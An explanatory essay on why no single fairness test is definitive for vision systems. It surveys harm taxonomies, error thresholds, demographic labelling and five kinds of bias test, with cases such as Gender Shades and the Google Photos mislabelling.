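# Why no single fairness test is definitive for vision systems, and how to interpret several tests together

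## What a fairness test of a vision system measures

A vision system is software that takes images as input and returns tags, captions, matches, search results or answers. A fairness test is a defined procedure that uses the system's behaviour, data or internals to assess how it treats social groups, such as women and men, or people of different races and religions. The result is usually a number, such as a count of offensive tags or the gap between two groups' error rates. To interpret that number, readers need to know what the system does, what harm the tester had in mind, and how the people pictured were assigned to groups.

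### What vision systems do

Image tagging attaches short labels to a picture to describe the salient things in it, such as objects, actions, facial expressions and sometimes social groups. Photo software uses the tags to let people search their pictures for a word like "beach". Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) stressed in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* that people read these tags, so the choice of tags affects what and whom they regard as important.

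Image captioning produces a sentence instead of a set of tags. Its most commonly mentioned use is describing pictures to blind and low-vision people. A caption has to leave out most of the picture. In an example from *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022), the caption for a photo of a kitchen mentions only the wooden cabinets and black appliances. A captioning system can also generate any word, whereas a tagging system normally picks from a fixed list, so nobody can write down in advance every harmful thing a caption might contain.

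Face recognition compares faces rather than describing them. NIST, the US standards agency, has tested face recognition software from 99 developers and distinguishes two tasks. One-to-one matching compares a new photo of someone with a photo of the person they claim to be, as when they unlock a phone or go through a passport check. One-to-many matching searches a database for a face, as an investigator might with a picture of a suspect.

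A vision-language model relates images and text, so people can ask it about a picture in ordinary words. For example, a traveller can photograph a timetable and ask when the next train leaves. Tests of these models use the same format. *FairLens* (2026) uses questions about 1,505 face photos, set in professional, legal and clinical scenarios. Some of these questions cannot be answered from the photo alone.

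### Two families of harm

In 2017 Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and colleagues distinguished two ways software can harm a social group. Harms of allocation deprive its members of an opportunity or resource, such as a job, a loan or a home. Representational harms lower the group's standing by changing what people believe about it. For example, an image search for "doctor" that returns more men than women presents medicine as men's work to everyone who sees the results, although no woman loses a job because of it.

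Katzman and colleagues considered vision systems less prone to harms of allocation, because organisations do not typically use them to hand out opportunities. That seems right for tagging and captioning, but it is less clear for face recognition. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) cites the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system generated thousands of false matches, according to the US Federal Trade Commission. A false match can get an innocent person removed from a shop. The legal and clinical scenarios in *FairLens* also concern settings where a model's answer could affect what somebody receives.

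Katzman and colleagues identify four types of representational harm. One is stereotyping, which repeats over-general beliefs about a group that help keep it subordinate. For example, some tagging systems systematically tag photos of women doctors as "nurse". A system can also stereotype without making a mistake. If it tags men by profession and women by appearance, every tag may be correct, but the pattern still suggests that men matter for their work and women for their looks.

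A vision system demeans a group when it portrays the group as less worthy of respect. In the best-known case, Google Photos tagged a picture of Black people "gorillas". The tag and the picture are unobjectionable separately, but pairing them is harmful because racists have long likened Black people to apes.

Erasing means failing to recognise a group, or the objects and activities associated with its identity. For example, a system erases Judaism in this sense if it has tags for Christian objects but does not tag a menorah as a menorah.

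Reifying is the least intuitive of the four. A system reifies a group when it treats the group's boundaries as natural, fixed and visible. For example, tagging a short-haired person in a photo as "man" is harmful whether or not the tag is correct, because it relies on the assumption that gender shows in a person's appearance. Having only two gender tags adds the assumption that there are only two genders.

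In that example, nobody asked the person in the photo how they identify. Katzman and colleagues call this denying people the ability to self-identify. They don't count it as a representational harm because they define those harms as affecting the standing of a group, and so all its members, whereas a tag applied without asking takes away some of one person's autonomy. They add that repeated denials can cause each of the four group harms. For instance, a system with no tag for non-binary people imposes a wrong tag on each of them and also erases them as a group.

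Wang and colleagues, by contrast, count the denial of self-identification as a representational harm, which gives them five types. The two papers share several authors, and the difference seems to reflect a revision rather than a disagreement, because the captioning study took its list from a 2021 workshop version of the tagging taxonomy, and the published 2023 version has four types. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) separates what a system does from the effects. It keeps stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as types of behaviour, and treats reifying and the denial of self-identification as effects. On this account, the denial of self-identification results whenever a system describes an individual as a member of a group, whether or not a stereotype is involved, and does not itself lead to stereotyping.

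In practice, someone who follows Wang and colleagues has a reason to count every imposed gender word as a harm, while someone who follows Katzman and colleagues would look for patterns in those words that affect a whole group.

### From a harm to a number

Stereotyping is what social scientists call a construct, something researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can observe. For example, they can observe that a photo of a woman doctor carries the tag "nurse", but they have to infer that the tag expresses a stereotype.

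In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) contrast measuring height with measuring socioeconomic status. A ruler can measure height, though someone still has to decide whether shoes count, or whether sitting height matters more for a wheelchair user. Socioeconomic status cannot be measured directly, so researchers infer it from income, wealth, education or occupation, each of which brings its own errors. Income itself can be mismeasured even when the arithmetic is correct. Britain's Universal Credit system measured a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages that arrived in a one-month window, so a person who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit money.

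*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) explains how to get from a construct to a number, using text that demeans social groups as its example. The tester first narrows the broad idea to an explicit definition, which names the groups it covers (here, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and the observable patterns that count, such as equating a group with an animal. The tester then creates an instrument, which consists of people to annotate the text, written guidelines for them, and a rule for adding up what they find. Finally, the tester gets a measurement by applying the instrument to a sample of the system's outputs.

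The same chain for a tagging system, with invented figures, might run as follows.

1. The harm is stereotyping, and in particular the belief that doctors are men and women in medicine are nurses.
2. The observable behaviour is the tag "nurse" on a photo of a doctor.
3. The test runs the system on 500 photos of women doctors and 500 photos of men doctors and counts the tag in each set.
4. The number is the gap. If the tag appears on 60 of the women's photos and 10 of the men's, the rates are 12% and 2%, and the gap is ten percentage points.

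Each link can fail. The belief about nurses is only one of many stereotypes about women, so a gap of zero would not show that the system is free of them. If the women in the photos wear scrubs more often than the men do, part of the ten-point gap comes from clothing. Whether the gap supports the conclusion that the system stereotypes women is a question of validity, which social scientists check in several separate ways.

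For some constructs, the first link is unsettled. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, found existing definitions of erasure either too broad to show what a tester needs to measure or too specific to one setting, such as image tagging, to apply elsewhere. They propose that an output erases something when it plays that thing down compared with another possible output that would do less to reproduce an unjust pattern. Their subject is language systems, but one of Katzman and colleagues' tagging examples fits the definition well. The tags "people", "walking" and "street" are accurate for a photo of women suffragists marching. They erase something only by comparison with tags that would mention women or protest, and only for someone who thinks the history of injustice against women bears on the picture. A tester who wants to count erasures therefore has to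 decide what the better tags would have been.

### Errors and thresholds

Many fairness tests count mistakes, and a system that gives yes-or-no answers can make two kinds. A false positive is a wrong yes, such as when a face recognition system accepts photos of two different people as one person, or a tagging system labels a patient "doctor". A false negative is a wrong no, such as when the face recognition system fails to match two photos of one person, or the tagging system leaves the "doctor" tag off a doctor.

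A vision system usually bases each answer on a score. A face recognition system gives every pair of photos a similarity score and accepts the pair if the score reaches a set threshold. The table shows invented counts for one system at two thresholds, from 1,000 pairs in which both photos show the same person and 10,000 pairs in which they show different people.

| Threshold | One person, accepted | One person, rejected (false negatives) | Two people, accepted (false positives) | Two people, rejected |
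|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 950 | 50 | 100 | 9,900 |
| 70 | 900 | 100 | 10 | 9,990 |

The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person pairs that the system wrongly rejects, and the false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person pairs that it wrongly accepts. At a threshold of 60, the FNMR is 5% (50 of 1,000 pairs) and the FMR is 1% (100 of 10,000). Raising the threshold to 70 with the same software doubles the FNMR to 10% and cuts the FMR to 0.1%.

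Real systems run at much stricter settings than these. To compare false matches in *FRTE Demographics*, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that three in 100,000 comparisons of different people pass as matches overall. A score has no meaning outside the algorithm that produced it. Some developers use a scale from 0 to 1 and others use 300 to 10,000, and NIST warns against reading a score as the probability of a match.

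An operator usually applies one threshold to everybody, because the system can't adjust it to the person in the photo. A fairness test can then compare false positive and false negative rates across groups at that threshold. How a higher error rate affects people depends on how the system is used. A false negative on a phone makes its owner try again, while a false positive in a police search puts an innocent person on a list of candidates for further scrutiny. An error can even benefit someone, as in NIST's example of a casino that mistakes an ordinary visitor for a big spender and offers free hospitality.

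### Who decides which group a person belongs to

Comparing groups also requires a group label for each person pictured, which is an annotation that assigns the person to a social group. A photo does not record group membership, so in most tests the label is a stranger's judgement based on the person's appearance, or a similar guess made by software.

The captioning study by Wang and colleagues used labels of this kind. Annotators marked the largest person in each photo as male or female and as having darker or lighter skin. The researchers acknowledged that these labels may not match how the people identify themselves. Using them may therefore have erased or mislabelled some people, which is the sort of harm the study was trying to measure. Some of the photos came from COCO, a widely used collection of captioned pictures. Such collections rarely document consent and identity in detail. According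 to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, the demographic information in COCO and two comparable datasets is limited, and none of it comes from the people pictured.

 Only four of the 27 datasets compared there mention that the people photographed gave consent.

*HumaniBench* (2025), which tests models with questions and captions about news photos, states openly that its labels for age, gender and race are visually judged. It tells annotators not to guess and lets them choose "unknown". *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) notes that a picture can reveal only perceived gender, and that visual cues are a poor guide to whether someone is non-binary. In one human-labelled dataset, fewer than 1% of the gender labels are "nonbinary". With so few examples, a test can reveal very little about how a system treats non-binary people.

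Some testers take demographic labels from records instead of judging them from appearance. NIST takes a person's sex from the data attached to government photos and uses country of birth as a substitute for ethnicity. *UFPR-PEs* (Diano, Biesseck and colleagues, 2026) is a face recognition test built from videos of 5,103 Brazilian politicians who had declared their own race or colour in election records. Its categories include *parda*, which 45.3% of Brazilians chose in the 2022 census and which has no direct equivalent in the schemes common in the United States and Europe. A person who declares *parda* has no obvious place among the five race labels in *FairLens* (White, Black, Asian, Indian and Other). Diano and colleagues acknowledge that electoral quotas and public funding may influence what a politician declares.

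The problem also occurs outside image data. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 200 datasets and noted that many fairness papers compare men and women in a popular German credit dataset, although its documentation shows that nobody can reliably recover the applicants' sex from the data.

A fairness test that uses appearance labels compares the system's results for people who look, to an annotator, like members of two groups. That comparison is reasonable for some harms, because a tagging system also relies only on appearance. It is weaker evidence about how the system treats people who identify with those groups.

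Katzman and colleagues sorted the published tests into five kinds, from searches for listed offensive tags to inspection of what a model has learned, and argued that no single kind is definitive. They concluded that each kind reveals a different side of a harm, so testers should use several and interpret each result in light of what its method can show.

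## Five kinds of test and what each can show

Katzman, Wang and colleagues drew their five kinds of test from studies presented as measuring unfairness, bias or discrimination in image tagging and related vision tasks. The belief behind each kind of test determines what counts as a problem, and therefore what it can mean when a test finds none.

### Incidence tests

In an incidence test, the tester first lists tags that should never appear, types of picture that should get no tags, or offensive pairings of a tag and a picture. The tester then runs the system on a set of photos, or searches its tag list or training data, and counts the matches. The test is based on the belief that some outputs are wrong wherever they occur, so it needs no comparison between groups. Katzman and colleagues cite researchers who used this kind of test to find lewd tags in popular training datasets, and tags for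 things that a photo can't show, such as a person's character.

Such a list has to include errors that repeat old insults, as the Google Photos case shows. Google released the app in May 2015, and within a couple of months Jacky Alciné, a software developer, found that it had labelled photos of himself and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". According to ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015), a senior Google engineer, Yonatan Zunger, said the software had also labelled people of all races as dogs. An error count would treat the two mistakes alike because both confuse a person with an animal, but only "gorillas" repeats an old racist insult. A tester has to know that history to put the pairing on the list.

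In The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023), two former Google employees blamed a shortage of photos of Black people in the training data and said the company had not asked enough employees to try the feature before launch. A test that included this pairing and plenty of photos of Black people would probably have caught the problem. Google later caught a similar problem in internal testing, when its Nest home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals, and fixed it before customers had the product.

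Google dealt with the Photos case by blocking the tag. In 2018 the company confirmed that it also blocked "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey", according to a Wired article in the AI Incident Database. When The New York Times tested the app with 44 pictures in 2023, the app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. An incidence test for "gorilla" would therefore have found no cases, even if the underlying model still confused Black people with apes.

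A test that checks only for the names of apes can miss other labels that carry the same insult. Kayser-Bril, in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, reported that an iPhone filed cartoon characters with dark skin under "Animals" and that Google's image-labelling service tagged them "Mammals". Neither system did this when the characters had lighter skin. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a handful of cartoons, and a white colleague said her own children had once been labelled "Animal".

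A clean incidence result covers only the pairings on the list, and nobody can list every offensive pairing beforehand. It also provides little evidence about rare events. If a system puts a listed tag on one photo in 1,000, a test on 3,000 randomly chosen photos will miss it about one time in 20. If the rate is one in a million, the same test will almost always miss it. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group, told the newspaper that with billions of users even a one-in-a-billion glitch will surface.

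### Distribution tests

Some harms lie in a pattern across many pictures, even though no single output is objectionable. A distribution test is used to look for such patterns. The tester chooses what to count, sorts the pictures by social group, and compares the rate for each group with the other groups' rates or with a reference.

In *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems* (2020), Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues counted the labels that Google Cloud Vision, a commercial tagging service, gave to images of members of the US Congress. They used the members' official portraits and a large set of images that the members had posted on Twitter, and paid crowd workers to check whether the labels were right. Images of women received three times as many labels about physical appearance as images of men. The researchers found similar patterns in Amazon's and Microsoft's services.

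Many of these labels were correct. A picture has far more true labels than a system will return, so the system can stereotype by choosing different true labels for women and men. The finding is hard to attribute to other differences between the portraits, because everyone in them has the same job, wears business clothes, faces the camera and had the picture taken for the same purpose.

Testers disagree on whether every difference in rates is a problem. Schwemmer and colleagues require only that rates be equal for pictures with the same content. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of the men and 40% of the women in a set of 200 portraits, half of them of women, wear suits. A system that tags every suit passes, even though it tags twice as many men as women. It fails if it tags all the men's suits but only half of the women's. Katzman and colleagues describe a broader belief, that different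 distributions are harmful even when the tags are right. On that view, the first system could fail too. A tester who reports a gap should say whether it accounts for differences in what the pictures contain.

Another version compares a group's share with a reference share, usually an equal split. Testers often apply it to the training data because they expect a system to do worse for groups it has rarely seen. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found in *Gender Shades* that people with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one collection of face photos and 86.2% of another. A result like this is a warning about a system trained on such data, but it doesn't show that the system has learned to treat anyone worse.

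The choice of reference can reverse the result. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) generated pictures of workers whose gender was unclear, such as a figure with no visible face, and asked four vision-language models to guess "male" or "female". One model, Qwen2-VL, guessed "female" for 67% of the nurse pictures. That is a lean of 17 percentage points towards women compared with an equal split, but a lean of 20 points towards men compared with the US labour force, in which 87.3% of nurses are women. The reference matters less for some jobs. Women are 92% of US hairdressers, and the models guessed "male" for 88% to 97% of the hairdresser pictures, so they lean towards men by either reference.

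A test can also compare a system's outputs with its training data, on the view that the system should not exaggerate the group differences it learned from. If women appear in 60% of the training photos tagged "kitchen", but in 75% of the new photos to which the system gives that tag, it has amplified the difference. Gendered Innovations, a Stanford University resource, describes a trained model that amplified a gender disparity from 33% to 68%. A system that exactly reproduces the stereotypes in its training data passes this test, so the value of a pass depends on how fair that data is.

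Equal tagging rates across groups can hide errors. A system that put the tag "nurse" on a random 5% of men's photos and a random 5% of women's photos would score perfectly on a distribution test, but its tags would be useless.

### Performance tests

A performance test checks for such errors. The tester runs the system on photos with known correct answers and compares its error rates across groups. The underlying belief is that a system should work equally well for everyone. Some performance tests cover tags for group membership itself, such as "woman". Others cover tags of any kind. Researchers have found, for instance, that systems recognise household objects less accurately in photos from some parts of the world than from others.

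*Gender Shades* is the best-known example. In 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. They used the official photos of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned skin types on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge skin cancer risk, and the researchers grouped the types into lighter and darker. They labelled each politician's gender based on name, title (such as "Ms") and photo. The table shows the share of each group that the software misclassified.

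| Software | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The overall figures don't show that darker-skinned women, who were 21.3% of the people in the photos, accounted for at least 61% of each system's errors. Looking at skin type alone would also be misleading, because Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men.

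To check whether higher-quality European photos could explain the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose photos had comparable resolution and the widest range of skin types. The software misclassified between 23.8% and 36.0% of darker-skinned women there, and no more than 5.7% of any other group. Some of the comparison groups were small, with only about 27 lighter-skinned women, but the gap is too large for that to explain it. A performance test can establish that a gap exists without identifying its cause, which is less certain here. The researchers noted that darker skin may go together with face shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

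These figures are out of date. When researchers repeated the test in August 2018, all three companies had released new versions, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups had fallen to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft, 3.6 for Face++ and 16.7 for IBM. The companies had not received the test photos, so it is less likely that they had simply trained on them. The repeat test added Amazon's software, which misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women.

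Some freely available software still has this problem. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) includes a test of three open classifiers on artificial faces from two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Two of the classifiers, InsightFace and DeepFace, were least accurate on Black women, with scores between 32.5% and 58.5%. The third, FairFace, scored at least 95.5% on women of every race in the test. Because the faces are artificial, these results are better evidence of differences between classifiers than of how often real women are affected.

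Other people objected to the task itself. Microsoft announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that from June 2022 it would no longer offer new customers software that inferred gender, age or emotion from a face. It cited the risk of stereotyping and discrimination, a concern that better accuracy would not resolve.

Whether a performance test finds a problem also depends on which groups and answers the tester included. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) summarises an earlier study of four commercial services. The services correctly classified between 95.1% and 100% of photos of people who had tagged themselves as women, but they did consistently worse on transgender people and could not label non-binary people. A test that offers only "male" and "female" as correct answers cannot detect the failure on non-binary people.

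Small groups pose another difficulty. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* introduced a Sony benchmark of 10,318 photos from 81 countries and areas, in which the people pictured reported their own pronouns and ancestry. The paper reports that models performed worse on older people, a gap it describes as previously undocumented. But when the researchers divided the photos by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone together, the median group had nine images. A system that gets 28% of images from such a group wrong would still have about a one-in-20 chance of getting all nine right.

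### Perturbation tests

In a perturbation test, the tester changes one aspect of a photo, runs the system on both versions and compares the answers to see whether that change made a difference. Researchers have retaken photos with props such as wigs, and have varied a characteristic using software that generates artificial faces. Where altering a picture is impractical, they have compared similar photos of different people, such as chief executives of different genders in the same pose.

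This kind of test is based on the beliefs that a system should not rely on accidental patterns in its training data and that certain features should not affect certain tags. A person's face, for example, should not affect which occupation the system assigns.

Kayser-Bril, in *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results*, describes an April 2020 test in which Google's service gave the label "gun" to a photo of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer. After someone laid a salmon-coloured patch over the hand, the service gave the same photo the label "monocular". Three days later, it no longer returned "gun".

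Because everything else in the photo stayed the same, the patch must have caused the change of tag. That is stronger evidence about cause than a distribution or performance test provides, but it covers only one photo. Google said that it had found objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones, and no sign of systemic bias related to skin tone. Agathe Balayn, a researcher who tried several images herself, suggested that the example might be an inaccuracy without any statistical bias. To settle the question, a tester would have to repeat the edit on many photos, in both directions, and count how often "gun" appeared for each skin tone. The patch may also have changed more than skin colour, for example by flattening the shading or making the hand look less like a hand. A tester could check this by adding patches of several other colours.

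Paired photos avoid artificial edits, but they don't control for other differences between the images. Photos of a male and a female chief executive, for example, can also differ in age, clothing and expression, and any of these could change the system's answer. Scores are also sensitive to backgrounds and objects, which makes the results harder to interpret.

Katzman and colleagues also describe a way to diagnose a performance gap. If the gap shrinks once the tester removes photos in which something covers the face, the covering probably caused much of it. They consider this cause less troubling than a system that responds to race or gender. It is still a problem for people whose faces are covered more often, for example by a veil.

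A clean result shows that the particular change did not affect the system's answers for those photos. That may be because the system gives everyone the same answer. In the study by Marin-Llobet and colleagues, all four models labelled every construction worker of unclear gender "male". A tester who changed something about those workers and got "male" both times would record no difference and miss the stereotype that all builders are men.

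### Internals tests

The last kind of test is based on the same beliefs as perturbation tests, but the tester looks for the unwanted influence directly, inside the model. Unlike the others, it usually requires access to the model itself, so outsiders can rarely apply it to a commercial service.

One technique produces a saliency map, an image that highlights the parts of a photo that mattered most for a tag. Typically, software calculates how much the tag's score would change if each part of the photo changed slightly. The tester then inspects the map, or measures how much the highlighted area overlaps with the object that the tag names. If the system tags a woman beside a truck "man" and the map highlights the truck, the system was probably relying on a link between trucks and men. If the map highlights her face, the explanation is less clear, because a face carries information about gender,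 age, race and expression.

A second technique tests whether the model has encoded a trait, meaning that the trait can be predicted from the numbers the model computes internally. The tester freezes the model, feeds it photos of people whose gender is known, and trains a small separate classifier, called a probe, to predict gender from those numbers. If the probe succeeds, the numbers contain information about gender.

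Whether the model uses the information is a separate question. A doctor may be able to estimate a patient's age from an X-ray without letting it affect the diagnosis. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* describes a probe of a model's internal numbers for 480 chest X-rays, which showed that the model encoded patients' sex, age and race beyond what three experienced radiologists could read from the same images. But *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) notes that it remains unclear how to establish whether a model uses such information.

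*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, which covers X-ray, eye and skin images, draws a firmer conclusion by presenting the encoding of traits such as race as a cause of unequal performance between groups. Finding both in one model suggests a causal link but doesn't establish it, because unbalanced training data could produce the encoding and the unequal performance separately.

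Marin-Llobet and colleagues found that what a model encodes can differ sharply from what it outputs. They converted the models' internal numbers for each patch of a picture into a form comparable with words, then checked whether the nearest gendered words were male, such as "father", or female, such as "mother". Shuffling the male and female labels on the words removed 98% of the signal, so the method was picking up a real gender association. For pictures of babysitters, the models' middle layers leaned female, but when asked to guess the person's gender, the models answered "male" 72% to 97% of the time, the opposite of what a tester would have predicted from the middle layers alone.

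The researchers then removed the gender information from the middle layers, which lowered the share of "female" answers. Adding a female signal there turned a "male" answer into "female", whereas adding a random signal did not. The encoded gender therefore had some influence on the answer, although other parts of the model usually outweighed it. Such experiments, which change a model's internal numbers and observe the output, are the best way to test whether the model uses the information it encodes.

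A clean result from a test of the model's internals means only that one method did not find one trait. A probe may fail because it is too simple to read the information in the form the model stores it. A saliency map that highlights the right object does not show whether the tag is an insult.

### Matching tests to harms

Katzman and colleagues made a grid to show that each of the five kinds of test could detect each of the four representational harms. The table restates their examples, using "richer" and "poorer" countries for what they call the Global North and Global South.

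| Test | Reifying | Stereotyping | Demeaning | Erasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidence | The tag list contains races | The tag list contains "boyish" and "girly" | The tag list contains racial slurs | The tag list contains "Bible" but neither "Quran" nor "Torah" |
| Distribution | Gender tags vary with hair length | Men get profession tags more often than other people | White people get "beautiful" more often than other racial groups | Foods from richer countries get their own names, and foods from poorer countries get "food" |
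| Performance | The system seems to assign gender tags perfectly, which is impossible | "Doctor" is more accurate for men | "Human" is more accurate for white people | Object tags are more accurate in photos from richer countries |
| Perturbation | Changing a person's appearance changes the gender tag | Standard portraits of politicians of different genders get different tags | Adding a cheongsam, a Chinese dress, to a photo produces the tag "costume" | Adding an assistive device to a photo of a person makes the system miss the tag "person" |
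| Internals | The model encodes gender although its makers did not intend it to tag gender | A saliency map highlights a truck when the system wrongly tags someone "man" | A saliency map highlights facial features when the system tags a person of colour "janitor" | A saliency map shows the system ignoring wheelchair users when it tags a group "people" |

The grid is a set of illustrations, and its creators say it is not exhaustive. Several cells fit less well than others.

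The weakest match is between performance tests and reification, the harm of treating a social category such as gender as a fixed, visible trait. A performance test assumes that equal accuracy is good, but here a perfect score is the evidence of harm, and no comparison between groups is involved. The objection is that the test's "correct" gender labels were based on appearance. Reaching that conclusion takes an argument about gender, because the score alone would look like a success.

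Incidence tests are an awkward match for erasing for another reason. They search for bad things that are present, whereas erasing concerns what is missing. The absence of "Torah" is evidence of erasing only because "Bible" is on the list, so the tester is comparing how the system covers different religions, much as in a distribution test.

The stereotyping example under perturbation doesn't alter a picture. It closely resembles the portrait comparison by Schwemmer and colleagues, which works equally well as a distribution test. The cheongsam example does alter a picture, but the offence lies in pairing "costume" with a traditional dress, and an unaltered photo of someone wearing one would reveal it too.

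The internals row has two weak cells. If a model encodes gender without letting it affect any output, it is hard to say whose beliefs about a group it has changed, because people normally see only its outputs. In the "janitor" example, the offensive part is the tag, and the map adds a possible reason for it. The tag would be just as insulting if the map had highlighted the person's overalls instead.

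The grid's main point still holds despite these strains, because most of the remaining cells are natural fits and every harm has several of them. But the strains suggest that the boundaries between the kinds of test are loose. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of published measures for AI ethics, had a similar problem with types of harm. Many of the measures it collected could fit more than one type, so it sorted them by how the original articles had described them. It counted 104 measures of representational harm this way.

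### Stereotyping through all five

Katzman and colleagues follow the harm of stereotyping through every kind of test. A hypothetical photo service can illustrate what each test would contribute. Suppose the stereotype of concern is that professional work is for men.

An incidence test would search the service's tags for words such as "girly". If the service has no such tags, the test would find no problem, but the tags could still convey the stereotype about work without using an offensive word.

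A distribution test would count profession tags. Suppose 30% of the photos of men get one, compared with 12% of the photos of women. The gap matches the stereotype, and it would matter even if every tag were true. But the tester does not yet know whether the men and women in the photos were equally likely to be at work.

A performance test can rule out differences in occupation by using only photos of doctors. If the service tags 90% of the men and 70% of the women as "doctor", the gap can't come from the women having other jobs, but it could still come from clothing or setting.

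The tester could then use matched portraits of male and female chief executives, with the same pose, background and style of dress. If the system labels the men's portraits "executive" and the women's "smile", clothing and setting are unlikely to explain the difference.

Finally, the tester could look at photos of women that the service wrongly tags "man". If saliency maps repeatedly highlight office desks, the service has probably learned to associate offices with men. That would help its developers decide what to fix, but they would need the earlier tests to find out how often the error happens.

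The service might respond by deleting "doctor" and "executive" from its tag list, as Google deleted "gorilla". The performance test would then have nothing to measure, and the gap in profession tags would probably shrink, but the association in the model would remain unchanged.

All five kinds of test produce numbers. Katzman and colleagues left qualitative methods, such as interviewing people about how they interpret the tags on their own photos, for later work. Those methods are directly relevant to stereotyping. For example, finding out whether viewers think less of a senator because the software tagged her "smile" requires studying viewers, which none of the five tests does. Published measures also focus mostly on the system. In *Measuring What Matters*, 83.8% of the measures for representational harm quantified properties of the model and 69.7% quantified properties of its output, with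 many doing both.

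## The argument that no single test is definitive

Katzman and colleagues drew their conclusion from the grid that matches five kinds of test to four kinds of harm. Their reasoning, which they give in a few sentences, has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Representational harms are constructs, which a tester has to infer from tags, captions and other outputs.
2. Every test of a construct captures only some sides of it and adds assumptions of its own.
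3. Each kind of test can serve several harms, and several kinds of test can serve each harm.
4. Therefore a single result neither establishes that a system causes a harm nor rules it out, and testers should combine several kinds of test.

Katzman and colleagues give the third premise the most space, but it can't support the conclusion alone. An ear thermometer and an oral thermometer can both detect a fever, and a nurse who has one doesn't need the other. Having several tests for a harm is a reason to run more than one only if each misses something that another would catch. The second premise is that each test does, and Katzman and colleagues support it with one sentence and a reference to Jacobs and Wallach.

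### What Jacobs and Wallach showed

In *Measurement and Fairness* (final version 2021), Jacobs and Wallach argued that many of the harms researchers attribute to unfair software come from a mismatch between a construct and its proxy in the data.

One of their cases is COMPAS, a program that scores US defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. It counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. But police arrest some innocent people and never catch some guilty ones, so the score partly reflects whom the police arrest.

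Another case is software that US health systems use to pick patients for extra care. It predicts each patient's future costs as a substitute for their needs, but people with poor access to care cost less than equally ill people with good access. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Even if the software predicted costs perfectly, it could still miss people who needed help.

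Neither case involves images, but both support the second premise. Arrests and costs each capture part of the construct. Each also adds an assumption, such as that equally ill patients cost the same, that proved false in a way that hurt a particular group.

Jacobs and Wallach adapted checks from political science, education and psychology to expose such mismatches. They treat validity as a matter of degree, to be supported with several kinds of evidence. Four of their checks are especially useful for vision systems.

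Content validity is the extent to which a test covers the whole construct and nothing else. A test of whether a tagging system erases Muslims might check only that "Quran" is on the tag list. The system could pass and still fail to tag people wearing hijabs as "person", which Katzman and colleagues count as erasing. People who have experienced the harm are often best placed to notice such gaps. Wallach and colleagues imagine a test for demeaning text that leaves out descriptions of disabled people as "inspirational". A test that used the same criteria to count demeaning captions would miss such descriptions too.

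Convergent validity is the extent to which a test's results agree with those of other, already validated tests of the same construct. Jacobs and Wallach describe a fifth-grade teacher, Sarah Wysocki, who got a low score from a program that rated teachers by test results, although her principal, colleagues and students' parents all praised her work. Similarly, someone testing a vision system might use software to count demeaning captions, then ask trained readers to check the same captions. If the software finds five in 1,000 and the readers find 40, the tester needs to find out which of them is wrong. Agreement is reassuring only if the other test is sound. COMPAS scores would probably agree with other scores based on arrests, because those scores would share the same error.

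Discriminant validity is how well a test avoids measuring something else by mistake. In the health case, the warning sign was the low share of Black patients. Black Americans have worse health on average, so a good measure of need should have selected more of them. Image tests are especially prone to this problem. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2023) argues that gender cues are so common in image collections that removing them is largely infeasible, partly because some of them may be necessary for recognising objects. So a test that compares tags for photos of women and men also compares whatever else differs between the photos. If men's photos get more profession tags, the tester could check whether they also get more tags like "building" and "car". If they do, the test may be measuring where people took the photos.

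Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use a test's results. When school districts judged teachers by their students' scores, teachers had a reason to teach to the test. In vision, a published ranking of gender classifiers by accuracy gives companies a reason to build more accurate ones. That may reduce the errors that Buolamwini and Gebru found for darker-skinned women, but it also spreads the belief behind reifying, that software can read gender from a face. On this view, an accurate measurement can still be a bad one to use.

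The other three checks are simpler. Face validity means the results look plausible, predictive validity means they predict related things the test did not include, and hypothesis validity means they fit what researchers already know about the construct.

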